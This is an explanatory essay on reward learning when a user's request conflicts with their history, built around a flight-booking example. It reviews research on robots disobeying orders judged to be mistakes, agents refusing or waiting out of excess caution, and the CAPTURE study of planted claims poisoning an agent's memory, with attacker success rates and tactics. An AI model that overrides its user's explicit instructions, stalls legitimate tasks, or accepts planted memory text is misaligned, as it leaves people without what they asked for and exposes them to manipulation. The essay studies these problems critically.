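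An assistant that considered only her two rewards would miss this. Bayes' rule rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so each reward gets about 50%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when sources conflict because of misspecification, every candidate reward fits at least one source very badly, and the rescaled belief is probably worthless.

A long history can hide the conflict again. If Alice has booked the $1 flight five times and asks for the shortest flight once, the assumption that she prefers cheap flights but often makes mistakes explains all six choices nearly four times as well as the assumption that she chooses at random, so her request looks like a mistake.

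Bobu and colleagues first tested their method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It allowed 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
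|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all candidates |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

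In the third case, the test missed a real problem because some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. In the fourth, it nearly gave a false alarm. The mathematically best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked careless.

For corrections, the robot compares a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm also drops a little, a much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as far, so the person probably didn't care about height. When another 12 people each made a single push, the robot's estimate of β was significantly higher if its model included the feature they were correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

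A final study with 12 new participants compared this robot with one that assumed it understood every push and learned from all of them. The participants saw the motion they were to teach, so the researchers knew the correct answer. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally (p = 0.9991). Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it as better at completing the task (p = 0.348).

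That last result is unsurprising, since the robot learned less from puzzling corrections. It never asked what they meant, so the studies support the detection test but not the proposal to stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might ignore such corrections, which would be dangerous if the person were pushing the arm away from something the robot could not represent.

The test becomes weaker as the robot's set of candidate rewards grows, because almost any single correction will fit at least one candidate. The robot then needs many varied examples to rule out every wrong candidate. Even when the test detects a problem, the robot cannot tell from it whether a feature is missing or the model of how people act is wrong.

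In a language-model agent, the problem may also lie in the step that turns words into numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied agents that use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the model estimates $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that a $10 payment would make up for swapping the first for the second. Ford and colleagues built statistical tests for such mismatches and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the model's answers. An agent could therefore find a contradiction that the person never expressed.

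### Contradictory corrections in repeated IRL

Amin and colleagues prove that, in repeated IRL, surprises never rule out the true reward. So if no candidate reward fits all the corrections, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. The paper does not propose this as a test, but it follows from the proof.

Suppose the parking car has a tolerance of 0.1 and initially estimates θ, its owner's personal reward for boxing in a neighbour, at 0. On Monday, the task reward is 0.4 higher for the tight space. The car takes it, but its owner objects and parks in the loose space. The tight space was therefore worse by more than 0.1, so θ must be below −0.5. On Friday, the task reward is 0.3 higher for the tight space. The car now takes the loose space, but the owner objects and parks in the tight one. This requires θ to be above −0.2, which contradicts Monday's bound.

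The ellipsoid algorithm would not detect the contradiction. It keeps the range −1 to 0 after Monday's correction and −0.5 to 0 after Friday's. Each cut leaves half of the range, so the range never becomes empty. To detect the contradiction, the car has to store the full inequality from each correction and check whether any reward satisfies all of them. Otherwise, the only warning comes when the total number of surprises exceeds the proven limit, which may happen much later or never.

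This test has the opposite weakness to the robot-arm test, because it makes no allowance for slips. It also depends on the corrections overlapping. If Monday's correction is about boxing people in and Friday's is about parking far from the door, some reward will probably fit both, even if the owner was wrong on one day.

### Several causes for the same contradiction

None of these tests shows which source is wrong. Alice's request could conflict with her history for at least four reasons, and the weights and the regret of 64 points would be the same in each case.

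| Why the sources disagree | Best flight today | What Alice will want next time |
|---|---|---|
| She misspoke and meant the cheapest flight | $1 | Cheap flights |
| She books cheap flights on impulse and regrets the lost time | $9 | Fast flights |
| She changed her mind after starting a busier job | $9 | Fast flights |
| She has to reach a wedding this evening | $9 | Cheap flights |

An assistant can therefore book the right flight and still draw the wrong conclusion about Alice's preferences. If it mistakes the wedding trip for a change of mind, it will overspend on her next holiday. The cause also affects how it should interpret later bookings. If Alice books another cheap flight next month, this is a lapse if the cause was impulse, but it suggests that her preference has changed back if the cause was a change of mind. Nor can the assistant choose a flight by counting rows. The $9 flight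 is right in three of the four, but misspeaking may be more common than the other three causes combined.

Records can conflict even when all of them are true. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 541 such cases for language-model agents with long-term memory. In 193 of them, a preference depends on a context that the user's request leaves out. In 121, the user's behaviour keeps changing back and forth, as when someone adopts a routine, abandons it and tries again. In the remaining 227, sources such as a written insurance policy and a spoken exception disagree, and the agent doesn't know which has authority.

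In these cases, an agent can't detect the conflict from any single memory, so it has to compare several. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often make this impossible. The systems tended to keep the facts from a user's past conversations but lose their context, timing or source. An assistant that remembers "books cheap flights" but not "for holidays" may see a contradiction where there was none, or discard one of the records and see no conflict.

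### Changed preferences and planted text

An assistant that reads web pages and shared documents also has to consider that someone other than the user may have written the statement that contradicts its memory. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned that a user likes detailed technical explanations, then reads in the sixth week that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, want brevity only in certain meetings, or be joking after a long answer. Someone else may also have planted the sentence in a document.

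Simple rules are bad at telling genuine claims from planted ones. Suppose an agent considers only how recently the user confirmed the old preference and where the new statement came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any rule using only these two facts, the rate of accepting planted claims plus the rate of rejecting genuine ones is at least 1 − TV. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how differently the two facts are distributed for genuine and planted claims. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In a matched set of simulated cases, TV was about 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least about 66%. A rule that trusted only the user's own channel reached this limit by accepting 21% of planted claims and rejecting 46% of genuine ones.

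Their system, also called CAPTURE, uses the whole history. A small language model first records what each statement claims, how widely and for how long it seems to apply, and where it came from. A second component keeps a belief about the user that changes with the time between messages. It gives a probability to each of six actions:

- keep the stored preference
- add a new preference
- narrow the stored preference to a particular context
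- replace it
- quarantine the claim, so that it cannot affect answers unless further evidence supports it within about 14 days
- ask the user

The agent asks when its uncertainty about these actions, measured as entropy, exceeds 1.24 nats. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action is certain and reaches 1.79 when all six are equally likely. A value of 1.24 falls between the entropy of an even split among three actions and that of an even split among four. Hossain and colleagues chose the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions.

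This rule measures how spread out the probabilities are but ignores what is at stake. An even split between keeping a preference and replacing it has an entropy of 0.69, which is too low to trigger a question, even though the two actions could lead to opposite answers.

### When asking beats every silent rule

Hossain and colleagues also prove when asking is worthwhile in a simpler setting. A claim is either genuine or planted, with equal probability before the agent sees any evidence, and either kind of error has a loss of 1. Let ζ be the probability that the claim is planted, given the evidence. Accepting the claim then has an expected loss of ζ, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − ζ. The smaller of the two, which Hossain and colleagues call e, is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve without asking.

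A question costs κ and brings back a wrong answer with probability ε. If the agent acts on the answer, its expected cost is κ + ε, whatever the evidence was. It should therefore ask whenever

e > κ + ε.

Averaged over all the evidence the agent might see, the best silent rule has an error of ½(1 − TV), where TV now covers everything the agent can observe. Even an agent that asks every time does better than every silent rule if

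κ + ε < ½(1 − TV).

In the simulated tests, the penalty for delaying an answer by one turn was about 0.094, and 8% of the users' answers were wrong, which adds up to about 0.174. The best silent rule that uses only recency and source has an error of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues present this comparison only as an illustration, because they did not establish that delay and error are measured in the same units.

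The comparison also becomes much closer with better evidence. A separate classifier that read the whole history was right 83.5% of the time, an error rate of 0.165. On these figures, an agent with that classifier would do slightly worse if it always asked, but it could still gain by asking about the claims it found hardest to judge.

The theorem assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the user's answer and that the answer is equally reliable for genuine and planted claims. Hossain and colleagues admit that the argument is partly circular, since they define a genuine change partly by what the user would confirm. The theorem also does not justify CAPTURE's threshold, which applies to the entropy over six actions. When some errors are worse than others, the agent needs the more general calculation of the value of information.

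### How well CAPTURE works

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated histories from 96 users that it had not seen in training.

| Method | Genuine updates followed | Planted claims that changed an answer | The same, with an adaptive attacker | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested | 41.2% |
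| Trust only the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Standard neural network trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE follows real changes almost as well as the most trusting method and accepts far fewer planted claims. Much of the gain comes from training on labelled examples, as the standard network's results show. The 11.5% figure counts only claims that later affected an answer, while 18.8% entered the memory the agent uses.

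The adaptive attacker could study a copy of the system and reword its claims accordingly, which more than doubled its success. Against this attacker, CAPTURE was no safer than the rule of trusting only the user's channel, although it still followed more genuine updates. About half of the successful attacks in the standard test used text that an attacker had written and the user had unknowingly passed on. In another 21%, the attacker repeatedly asserted a small change, which is hard to distinguish from a user gradually changing their mind.

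These results come mostly from simulated users, and the same kind of program generated both the training and the test histories. When Hossain and colleagues planted claims in the histories of 40 real participants, 12% of the claims succeeded, but the researchers had written those claims too. Twelve outside testers who had not seen the system succeeded in 18.3% of their attempts.

People who read the same evidence sometimes disagree about the cause of a contradiction. Three annotators labelled 720 events. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.78 on whether a claim was authentic and 0.67 on which of the six actions to take. Asking questions gave CAPTURE information that the record lacked. Without questions, the share of genuine updates it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of planted claims that succeeded rose by 5 points.

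## What happens when the agent settles a conflict by itself

In a silent resolution, the agent settles the conflict by its own rule, without telling or asking the person. For Alice's flights, the three simplest rules are to follow her words, to follow her past choices, and to average the two sets of weights. Averaging (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) gives (−5, −5). The four flights then score −50, −35, −40 and −50, so the assistant books the $2 flight.

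| Rule | Flight | Loss if her words are right | Loss if her past choices are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow her words | $9, 1 hour | 0 | 64 |
| Follow her past choices | $1, 9 hours | 64 | 0 |
| Average the weights | $2, 5 hours | 29 | 5 |

Whichever rule the assistant uses, Alice sees only a booking, with no sign of any doubt. Under the third rule, she gets a flight that neither source recommended.

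### Following the words or the history

An agent has good reasons to do what the person asks, but literal obedience can also fail. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) note in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a coffee robot that ignored orders would not sell well, and that disobedience in a highly capable system could lead to deaths. A request is also newer than the history and may reflect something the history cannot, such as this evening's wedding. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, though not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. In Ellis and Huang's lotteries, more people's behaviour was predicted better by their past choices than by their instructions.

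Milli and colleagues model a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders, which the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows the reward function, and the robot can learn about it only from the orders. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. A blindly obedient robot carries out every mistake, while a robot that learns from all the orders so far can take the action that is best on average under its beliefs. Milli and colleagues prove that the learning robot never has a lower expected reward than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

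Suppose Alice's true weights are (−9, −1) and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example. She asks for the $2 flight 37% of the time, which loses her 5 points, and very occasionally for one of the faster flights, which loses her much more. An assistant that had learned her weights could book the $1 flight every time and gain about 2.4 points per booking, but it would have to disobey 39% of her requests. In the long run, the robot in this model obeys only the orders that are right by the person's true weights. It can gain more when the person makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

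The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, when the robot's model lacked some features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

Missing features have this effect because they make sensible orders look like mistakes. Say Alice asks for a fifth flight, which costs $6 and takes six hours, because it lands near her mother's house. An assistant that compares flights only by cost and duration will rank the $2 flight higher, since it is both cheaper and faster. It will treat her order as a mistake and override it, and it will do the same the next time she visits.

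Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to check whether it is missing features. The robot starts by obeying a number of orders, ten in their simulations. For each one, it finds the reward function that makes that single order most likely and checks whether it would have followed the order under that function. If its features are right, it almost always would, since most orders are best under some set of weights. If it often would not, a feature is probably missing, and the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, the robot with this check did better than the one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

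The check relies on the robot using the most likely reward function and ignoring its prior beliefs. A robot that uses this estimate also takes the same actions even if it is wrong about β, the person's reliability, because the error only rescales the weights. The robot that would be optimal with a perfect model can make worse choices when its β is wrong. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

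These results apply only indirectly to Alice. In the model, the robot compares each order with earlier orders, whereas Alice's assistant has to compare an instruction with bookings she made herself. The model also covers only one of the four explanations for her request, that she misspoke. An assistant that treats every unusual request as a slip would book her on the nine-hour flight to the wedding.

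### Averaging the weights

If the assistant thinks each reward function has a 50% chance of being right, a flight's expected score is the average of its two scores, which is also its score under the average weights. Averaging is therefore the best rule for an agent that has to act immediately on those beliefs. It also reduces the largest possible loss in the table from 64 points to 29.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues relate this rule to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It suggests that maximizing a fixed weighted sum of several people's utility functions leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no alternative is better for one of them without being worse for another. An assistant that averages would never book the $6 flight of six hours based on cost and duration alone. But the theorem assumes that all the utility functions are correct, whereas Alice is one person and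 at least one of her two reward functions is wrong.

The designer also has to choose how much the stated weights count in the average. Below 12.5%, the assistant books the $1 flight. Between 12.5% and about 59% it books the $2 flight, from there to about 81% the $6 flight, and above that the $9 flight. The designer can therefore get any of the four flights by adjusting one number, and may do so without noticing. For example, the weights (−10, −90) lead to the same choice of flight as (−1, −9) when used alone, but if the assistant stores Alice's request as (−10, −90), an equal average comes to (−9.5, −45.5) and the assistant books the $9 flight.

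Averaging can also discard something both sources agree on. Suppose that the $1 and $9 flights are refundable and the other two are not. Alice's words and her history both lead to a refundable ticket, but their average leads to a nonrefundable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct a similar abstract example. The agreement may be a coincidence, but if Alice cares about refunds, the compromise is worse than following either source alone.

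### Multiplying the probabilities

Unlike averaging, Bayes' rule takes into account how strongly each source supports its answer. If the two sources are independent given the true reward, the agent multiplies the probabilities they assign to each hypothesis and rescales the products to add up to one. This works well when the sources agree. If there are two hypotheses and both sources give the same one 90%, its combined probability is almost 99%.

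When the sources conflict, the result can be absurd. The standard example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the R Project's version, *Zadeh Example*, two doctors examine the same patient.

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

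Both doctors consider a brain tumour very unlikely, yet the combined result makes it certain. Zadeh was criticising Dempster's rule, which combines evidence in a more general theory of belief. He questioned the rule in a 1979 Berkeley memorandum, cited in *On the Combinality of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), and again in a 1984 book review. Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, a text from the 1980s, notes that ordinary Bayesian updating gives exactly the same result if the numbers are likelihoods.

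Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory, replied that the answer is correct if both experts are perfectly reliable. The first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour is left. If the experts are not perfectly reliable, the agent should first set aside a small part of each expert's probability for the chance that the opinion is worthless. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) accepts this reply as convincing.

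Cohen is less satisfied. With a doubt of 1% about the first expert and 2% about the second, the first expert's favourite gets 66%, the second's gets 32%, and the middle hypothesis falls from certainty to about 1%. These small doubts reverse the conclusion, and the one-point difference between them makes the first expert's favourite twice as likely as the second's. With doubts of 29% and 30%, the same difference leaves the two favourites nearly level, at about 42% and 40%. Shafer's theory also requires the agent to choose these doubts as if it did not know what the experts had concluded, so the agent cannot take the conflict itself as a sign that one of them is unreliable, as most people would.

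Others blame the way the problem is set up. The first doctor may have given concussion a zero without ever considering it, so the zero may not mean that concussion is impossible. The R Project's example assumes only that at least one doctor has the right diagnosis, which gives meningitis and concussion about 49.5% each and the tumour 1%. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) also describes an even split between the two favoured diagnoses as more reasonable when experts are fallible.

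This can happen to Alice even if no probability is exactly zero. Suppose the assistant adds (−5, −5) to the two reward functions it is considering and starts by treating all three as equally likely. As before, Alice has booked the $1 flight once and now asks for the shortest flight, and β is 0.1. Each of the original reward functions makes one of these choices very unlikely. The new one gives each choice a probability of only 11%, so it gives the pair a probability of 1.2%. That is about 18 times the probability under either of the others, so the assistant becomes 90% sure of (−5, −5) and books the $2 flight. Yet someone choosing at random would have made this pair of choices five times as often as the new reward function predicts.

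Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare a version of this rule with other methods. It assumes that each source reports the true weights plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. For Alice, the combined belief is centred on (−5, −5) with a standard deviation of 0.71 on each weight, so everything she has said and done is more than five standard deviations from the centre.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

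An agent can also reconsider what the stated specification means. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that people who write a reward function usually have certain situations in mind, and check only that it works in those. The agent should therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting for which the designer wrote it. They assume that a designer whose true weights are θ writes down the weights θ_S with probability

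P(θ_S | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ_S).

Here φ_S is the list of total features that the agent would collect, on average, by following θ_S in the original setting. The product θ·φ_S measures how good that behaviour is under the true weights, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(θ | θ_S) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·φ_S) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written. It is hard to calculate because the agent has to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use either a sample of reward functions or an approximation. In the approximation, the agent follows θ_S in the original setting, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary IRL.

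The formula depends on the stated weights only through the behaviour they produce. On the four original flights, (−1, −9) and (−1, −4) both lead to the $9 flight, so they count as the same evidence, and the assistant no longer infers anything from the number nine. The original setting can even make a conflict disappear. Suppose Alice gave her instruction when the only flights were ($2, 2h) and ($5, 6h). The shortest flight was also the cheapest, so someone who cared mostly about money could have given the same instruction. The assistant should treat the instruction as very weak evidence about how she trades money against time.

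Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer never thinks about lava, which covers 5% of the test map. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot can work out that any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it can't tell from the stated reward whether the designer wants it to avoid lava.

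In two of the four versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One of these only added lava. The other used two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The remaining two versions were harder because the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, with no lava indicator. The designer's reward was a formula fitted to those numbers in one version and a score based on a terrain classifier in the other. The robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than the robots that took the reward literally, although the classifier version was much harder for every method.

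A robot that knows it is uncertain about lava can still enter it if it maximizes expected reward, because it then acts on the average of its beliefs as though it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible reward functions, score each step by the function that rated it lowest, and choose the path with the highest total. Such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

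Worst-case planning also depends on what the agent compares each option with. With only Alice's two original reward functions, the $2 flight has the best worst-case raw score, −47. But if the assistant scores each flight by how much better or worse it is than the $9 flight, all the others score below zero under her stated weights, so it picks the $9 flight, whose worst case is zero. If it compares every flight with the $1 flight instead, it picks the $1 flight for the same reason. In preliminary tests in Lavaland, the best reference point was the average set of features from training, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

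The experiments used simulated designers whose errors followed a simple pattern. The method can only find reward functions that the agent's features can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the agent's uncertainty well, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) later developed such queries in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

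### What a combined belief should preserve

Krasheninnikov and colleagues extend inverse reward design to two conflicting reward functions, in a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). When a conflict shows that at least one source is wrong, they want the agent to retreat to a wider range of possible reward functions. It should still be able to act before it has resolved every uncertainty, since nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. They set out four desiderata for the agent's combined belief:

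1. It should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. For Alice, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) to the two originals. The true reward may be one of these if each source is wrong about a different feature.
2. It should include the tradeoffs in between. Alice may value an hour at more than her history suggests but less than her words do, and this range covers all four flights.
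3. It should be informative. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the belief should lead to it too.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviour recommended by each source comes up about equally often.

The third desideratum has three versions. The strong version applies to each feature separately, so if both sources lead to a refundable ticket, every reward function in the belief must also lead to one, even if the sources disagree about the flight. The medium version applies only when the two sources agree on every feature of the behaviour. The weak version applies only when all the combinations in the first desideratum lead to the same behaviour.

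### How MIRD works

MIRD does not mix the weights themselves. It mixes the behaviour that they lead to, and then looks for weights that explain the mixture. To draw one reward function from the combined belief, the agent does the following:

1. It picks a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours. Each one comes from an agent that follows the first reward function with probability b, and otherwise from one that follows the second.
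3. It treats the whole set as demonstrations by a single noisily rational person, and uses IRL to find the reward function that best explains them.

The agent repeats these steps to get a sample of reward functions. The IRL method in the third step finds a reward function that leads to bookings with the same average features as the demonstrations. If 30% of the simulated bookings are the $9 flight and 70% are the $1 flight, bookings under that reward function average $3.40 and 6.6 hours.

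The main guarantee follows from this. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, so if a behaviour's features are an average of those from the two sources, its true value is the same average of their true values, which can't be lower than the lower of the two. So if the agent follows a reward function drawn by MIRD with the same degree of noisy rationality, the expected result is no worse than that of the worse of the original two reward functions.

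This is the best possible guarantee for following a reward function drawn from the belief, but it is modest, since following one of the sources at random also satisfies it. In Alice's case, it still allows the full loss of 64 points, whereas averaging the weights could lose at most 29. However, MIRD preserves whatever the sources agree on, so it would always choose a refundable ticket in the earlier example.

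A reward function that reproduces the right behaviour can still be wrong about the person. Suppose half of the simulated bookings are the $1 flight and half the $9 flight, with nothing in between. Dollars and hours add up to ten for each of these flights, but to only seven and eight for the other two. The only explanation for someone choosing both extremes and never the middle is that she likes both paying and waiting, to the same degree. MIRD would therefore infer positive weights for both. This makes no difference on the original flights, but if a $10 flight of ten hours appeared, the assistant would book it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not work through this case, but they do warn that matching behaviour is not enough when the agent moves to a new environment, where the belief needs to contain the true reward.

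MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), a variant of MIRD for such cases, simulates behaviour from all the combinations in the first desideratum. For Alice, (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) both lead to the $2 flight, so the assistant would consider that flight too. The number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources disagree, so twenty such features produce more than a million.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two methods with five simpler ones:

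- Adding the two sets of weights, which amounts to averaging them, satisfies only the medium and weak versions of informativeness.
- The method with normally distributed noise has the opposite strengths. It covers the combinations and the tradeoffs in between, but it is neither informative nor balanced.
- Mixing the two sets of weights in random proportions is informative in the medium and weak senses and roughly balanced, but does not meet the first two desiderata.
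- Mixing all the combinations in random proportions meets the first two and is roughly balanced, but is informative only in the weak sense.
- Picking one of the combinations at random covers them all, is balanced and is informative in the weak sense, but misses the tradeoffs in between.

MIRD is balanced and is the only method that is informative in the strong sense. However, it meets neither of the first two desiderata when the sources disagree about more than one feature. MIRD-IF is balanced and meets both, but it is informative only in the weak sense.

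This scorecard records whether a belief includes the right reward functions, but not how much probability it gives them. The method with normally distributed noise gets full marks for covering the combinations and tradeoffs, although it gives Alice's two original reward functions almost no probability. Mixing the weights in random proportions works better for the flights than its marks indicate. With the distribution that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use for the proportions, each of the four flights is best between 16% and 33% of the time. An assistant trying to work out which flights are still in question would find this more useful than MIRD's belief, which leaves out the middle two.

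### The Cooking experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested all seven methods in a small simulated kitchen, with five random seeds for each result. The agent can make flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone, so the agent can use up an ingredient before it learns what the person wants.

To keep its options open, the agent uses a modified version of a method called attainable utility preservation. It first calculates the impact of each action:

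Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

The average runs over the reward functions r in the agent's belief, and Q_r(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect under r if it took action a in state s. The impact is therefore the average future reward that the agent would lose access to by taking the action instead of waiting. The agent multiplies the impact by a caution factor λ, subtracts the product from the expected reward and takes the action with the highest result. Earlier versions of the method penalized an entire plan if it would have a large impact, whereas this one lets the agent start such a plan and stop just before the step that would remove an option.

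Suppose the agent has one piece of dough and assigns equal probability to the person wanting only cake or only toast, each worth 1. Baking the cake has an expected reward of 0.5 but also an impact of 0.5, since it rules out the toast. With λ = 1, the reward minus the impact penalty is zero. Waiting has no impact and keeps an expected reward of nearly 0.5 available, so the agent waits. This reason for waiting doesn't apply to turning flour into dough, because both dishes need dough.

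In the test of balance, one source valued only toast, with a weight of 1, and the other valued only cake, with a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent was supposed to make dough and then stop. Adding the weights always led it to make toast, because toast had the larger weight. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the preference for toast override the one for cake, because they are based on the behaviour each source would produce, and even a small reward for cake leads the agent to make cake. MIRD-IF was slightly less robust than MIRD because, of the four combinations it draws on, two favour toast, one favours cake, and one values neither.

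But MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes led the agent to do nothing. If all the simulated behaviours in a set happen to show someone making toast, the IRL step may conclude that the person dislikes cake and dough, when the person is indifferent to them. Enough of these negative weights can stop the agent from making dough, even though both sources lead to a dish that requires it.

Another test shows why no method can satisfy all the desiderata. One source valued cake at 3, the other valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. Neither source would lead the agent to make pasta, so if the agent trusts them on this, it should turn the flour into dough. But both could be wrong, the first about cake and the second about toast, in which case pasta is the best dish and the agent should keep the flour. MIRD led it to make dough, as did mixing the two sets of weights in random proportions. MIRD-IF and the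 three other methods that cover the combinations led it to keep the flour.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each result as a success under one desideratum and a failure under the other. The more an agent relies on what the sources have in common, the more useful work it can do, but the worse it does if the sources share an error or have different errors. The weights do not show which case applies.

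An agent can also be too cautious. In a third test, both sources gave cake a positive value. One value was 1, and the other, which the agent had inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, was about 0.1. With six of the methods, the agent baked another cake. With the method that used normally distributed noise, it did not, because that method left a probability of about 22% that the person disliked cake.

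Krasheninnikov and colleagues see the pause over the dough as a chance for the agent to learn more about the reward. In the flight example, they propose that the assistant ask Alice about the tradeoff before booking. They did not test this, and the simulated kitchen has nobody to ask. They name active reward learning as the main task for future work. MIRD would also need changes for realistic settings, because it requires a complete model of the environment and a separate run of IRL for each reward function it samples.

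An agent that waits without asking is still settling the conflict by a rule it hasn't told the user about. Buying any of the four nonrefundable tickets rules out the other three, so a sufficiently cautious assistant would buy none of them, and Alice would miss the wedding.

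## When a question is worth its cost

Alice could end the assistant's doubts by answering a question, but the question would interrupt her and delay the booking. Asking is worthwhile only if the agent expects the answer to improve the outcome by more than the interruption and delay worsen it. The expected improvement, before subtracting the query cost, is the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and treats the decision to interrupt a task with a question as a special case.

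To calculate the value, the agent considers every answer e that the person might give:

Value of information = Σ P(e) max E[r(a) | e] − max E[r(a)]

Each maximum runs over the available options a. The sum is the reward the agent expects if it asks and then picks the best option given the answer. The last term is the reward it expects from its best choice without asking. The agent should ask if the difference is larger than the query cost.

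Suppose the assistant gives each of Alice's two reward functions a probability of 50%. Without asking, its best choice is the $2 flight, with an expected score of −35. If Alice can say for certain which reward function is right, the assistant books either the $9 flight or the $1 flight and scores −18 in both cases. Her answer therefore raises the expected score by 17 points. Asking is worthwhile if it subtracts 10 points from the score, for a net gain of 7, but not if it subtracts 20.

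Like regret, the 17 points depend on how the assistant scales the two reward functions. If it converts both to dollars before averaging, the best choice without asking is the $9 flight, and the answer is worth only about $3.56. An assistant that put the cost of interrupting Alice at $5 would then not ask. The query cost can also change from one minute to the next. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that people's performance on a task depended on when they were interrupted.

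### Why a free answer cannot lower the expected reward

An agent that gets an answer for free can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. So it cannot expect to lose by listening, and it gains whenever an answer leads it to a better option. The proof is one line:

Σ P(e) max E[r(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) E[r(a) | e] = max E[r(a)]

The agent may pick a different option after each answer on the left, but must pick one option for all answers in the middle. The left and middle are equal only if a single option is best whatever the person says.

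The proof is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson had already published the result in 1931.

One assumption Skyrms lists for the proof is that asking does not change the options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello is sure that his match is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. Waiting for a reply can also remove options. If every flight except the $9 one sold out while the assistant waited for Alice, its expected score would be −50, 15 points worse than booking the $2 flight at once.

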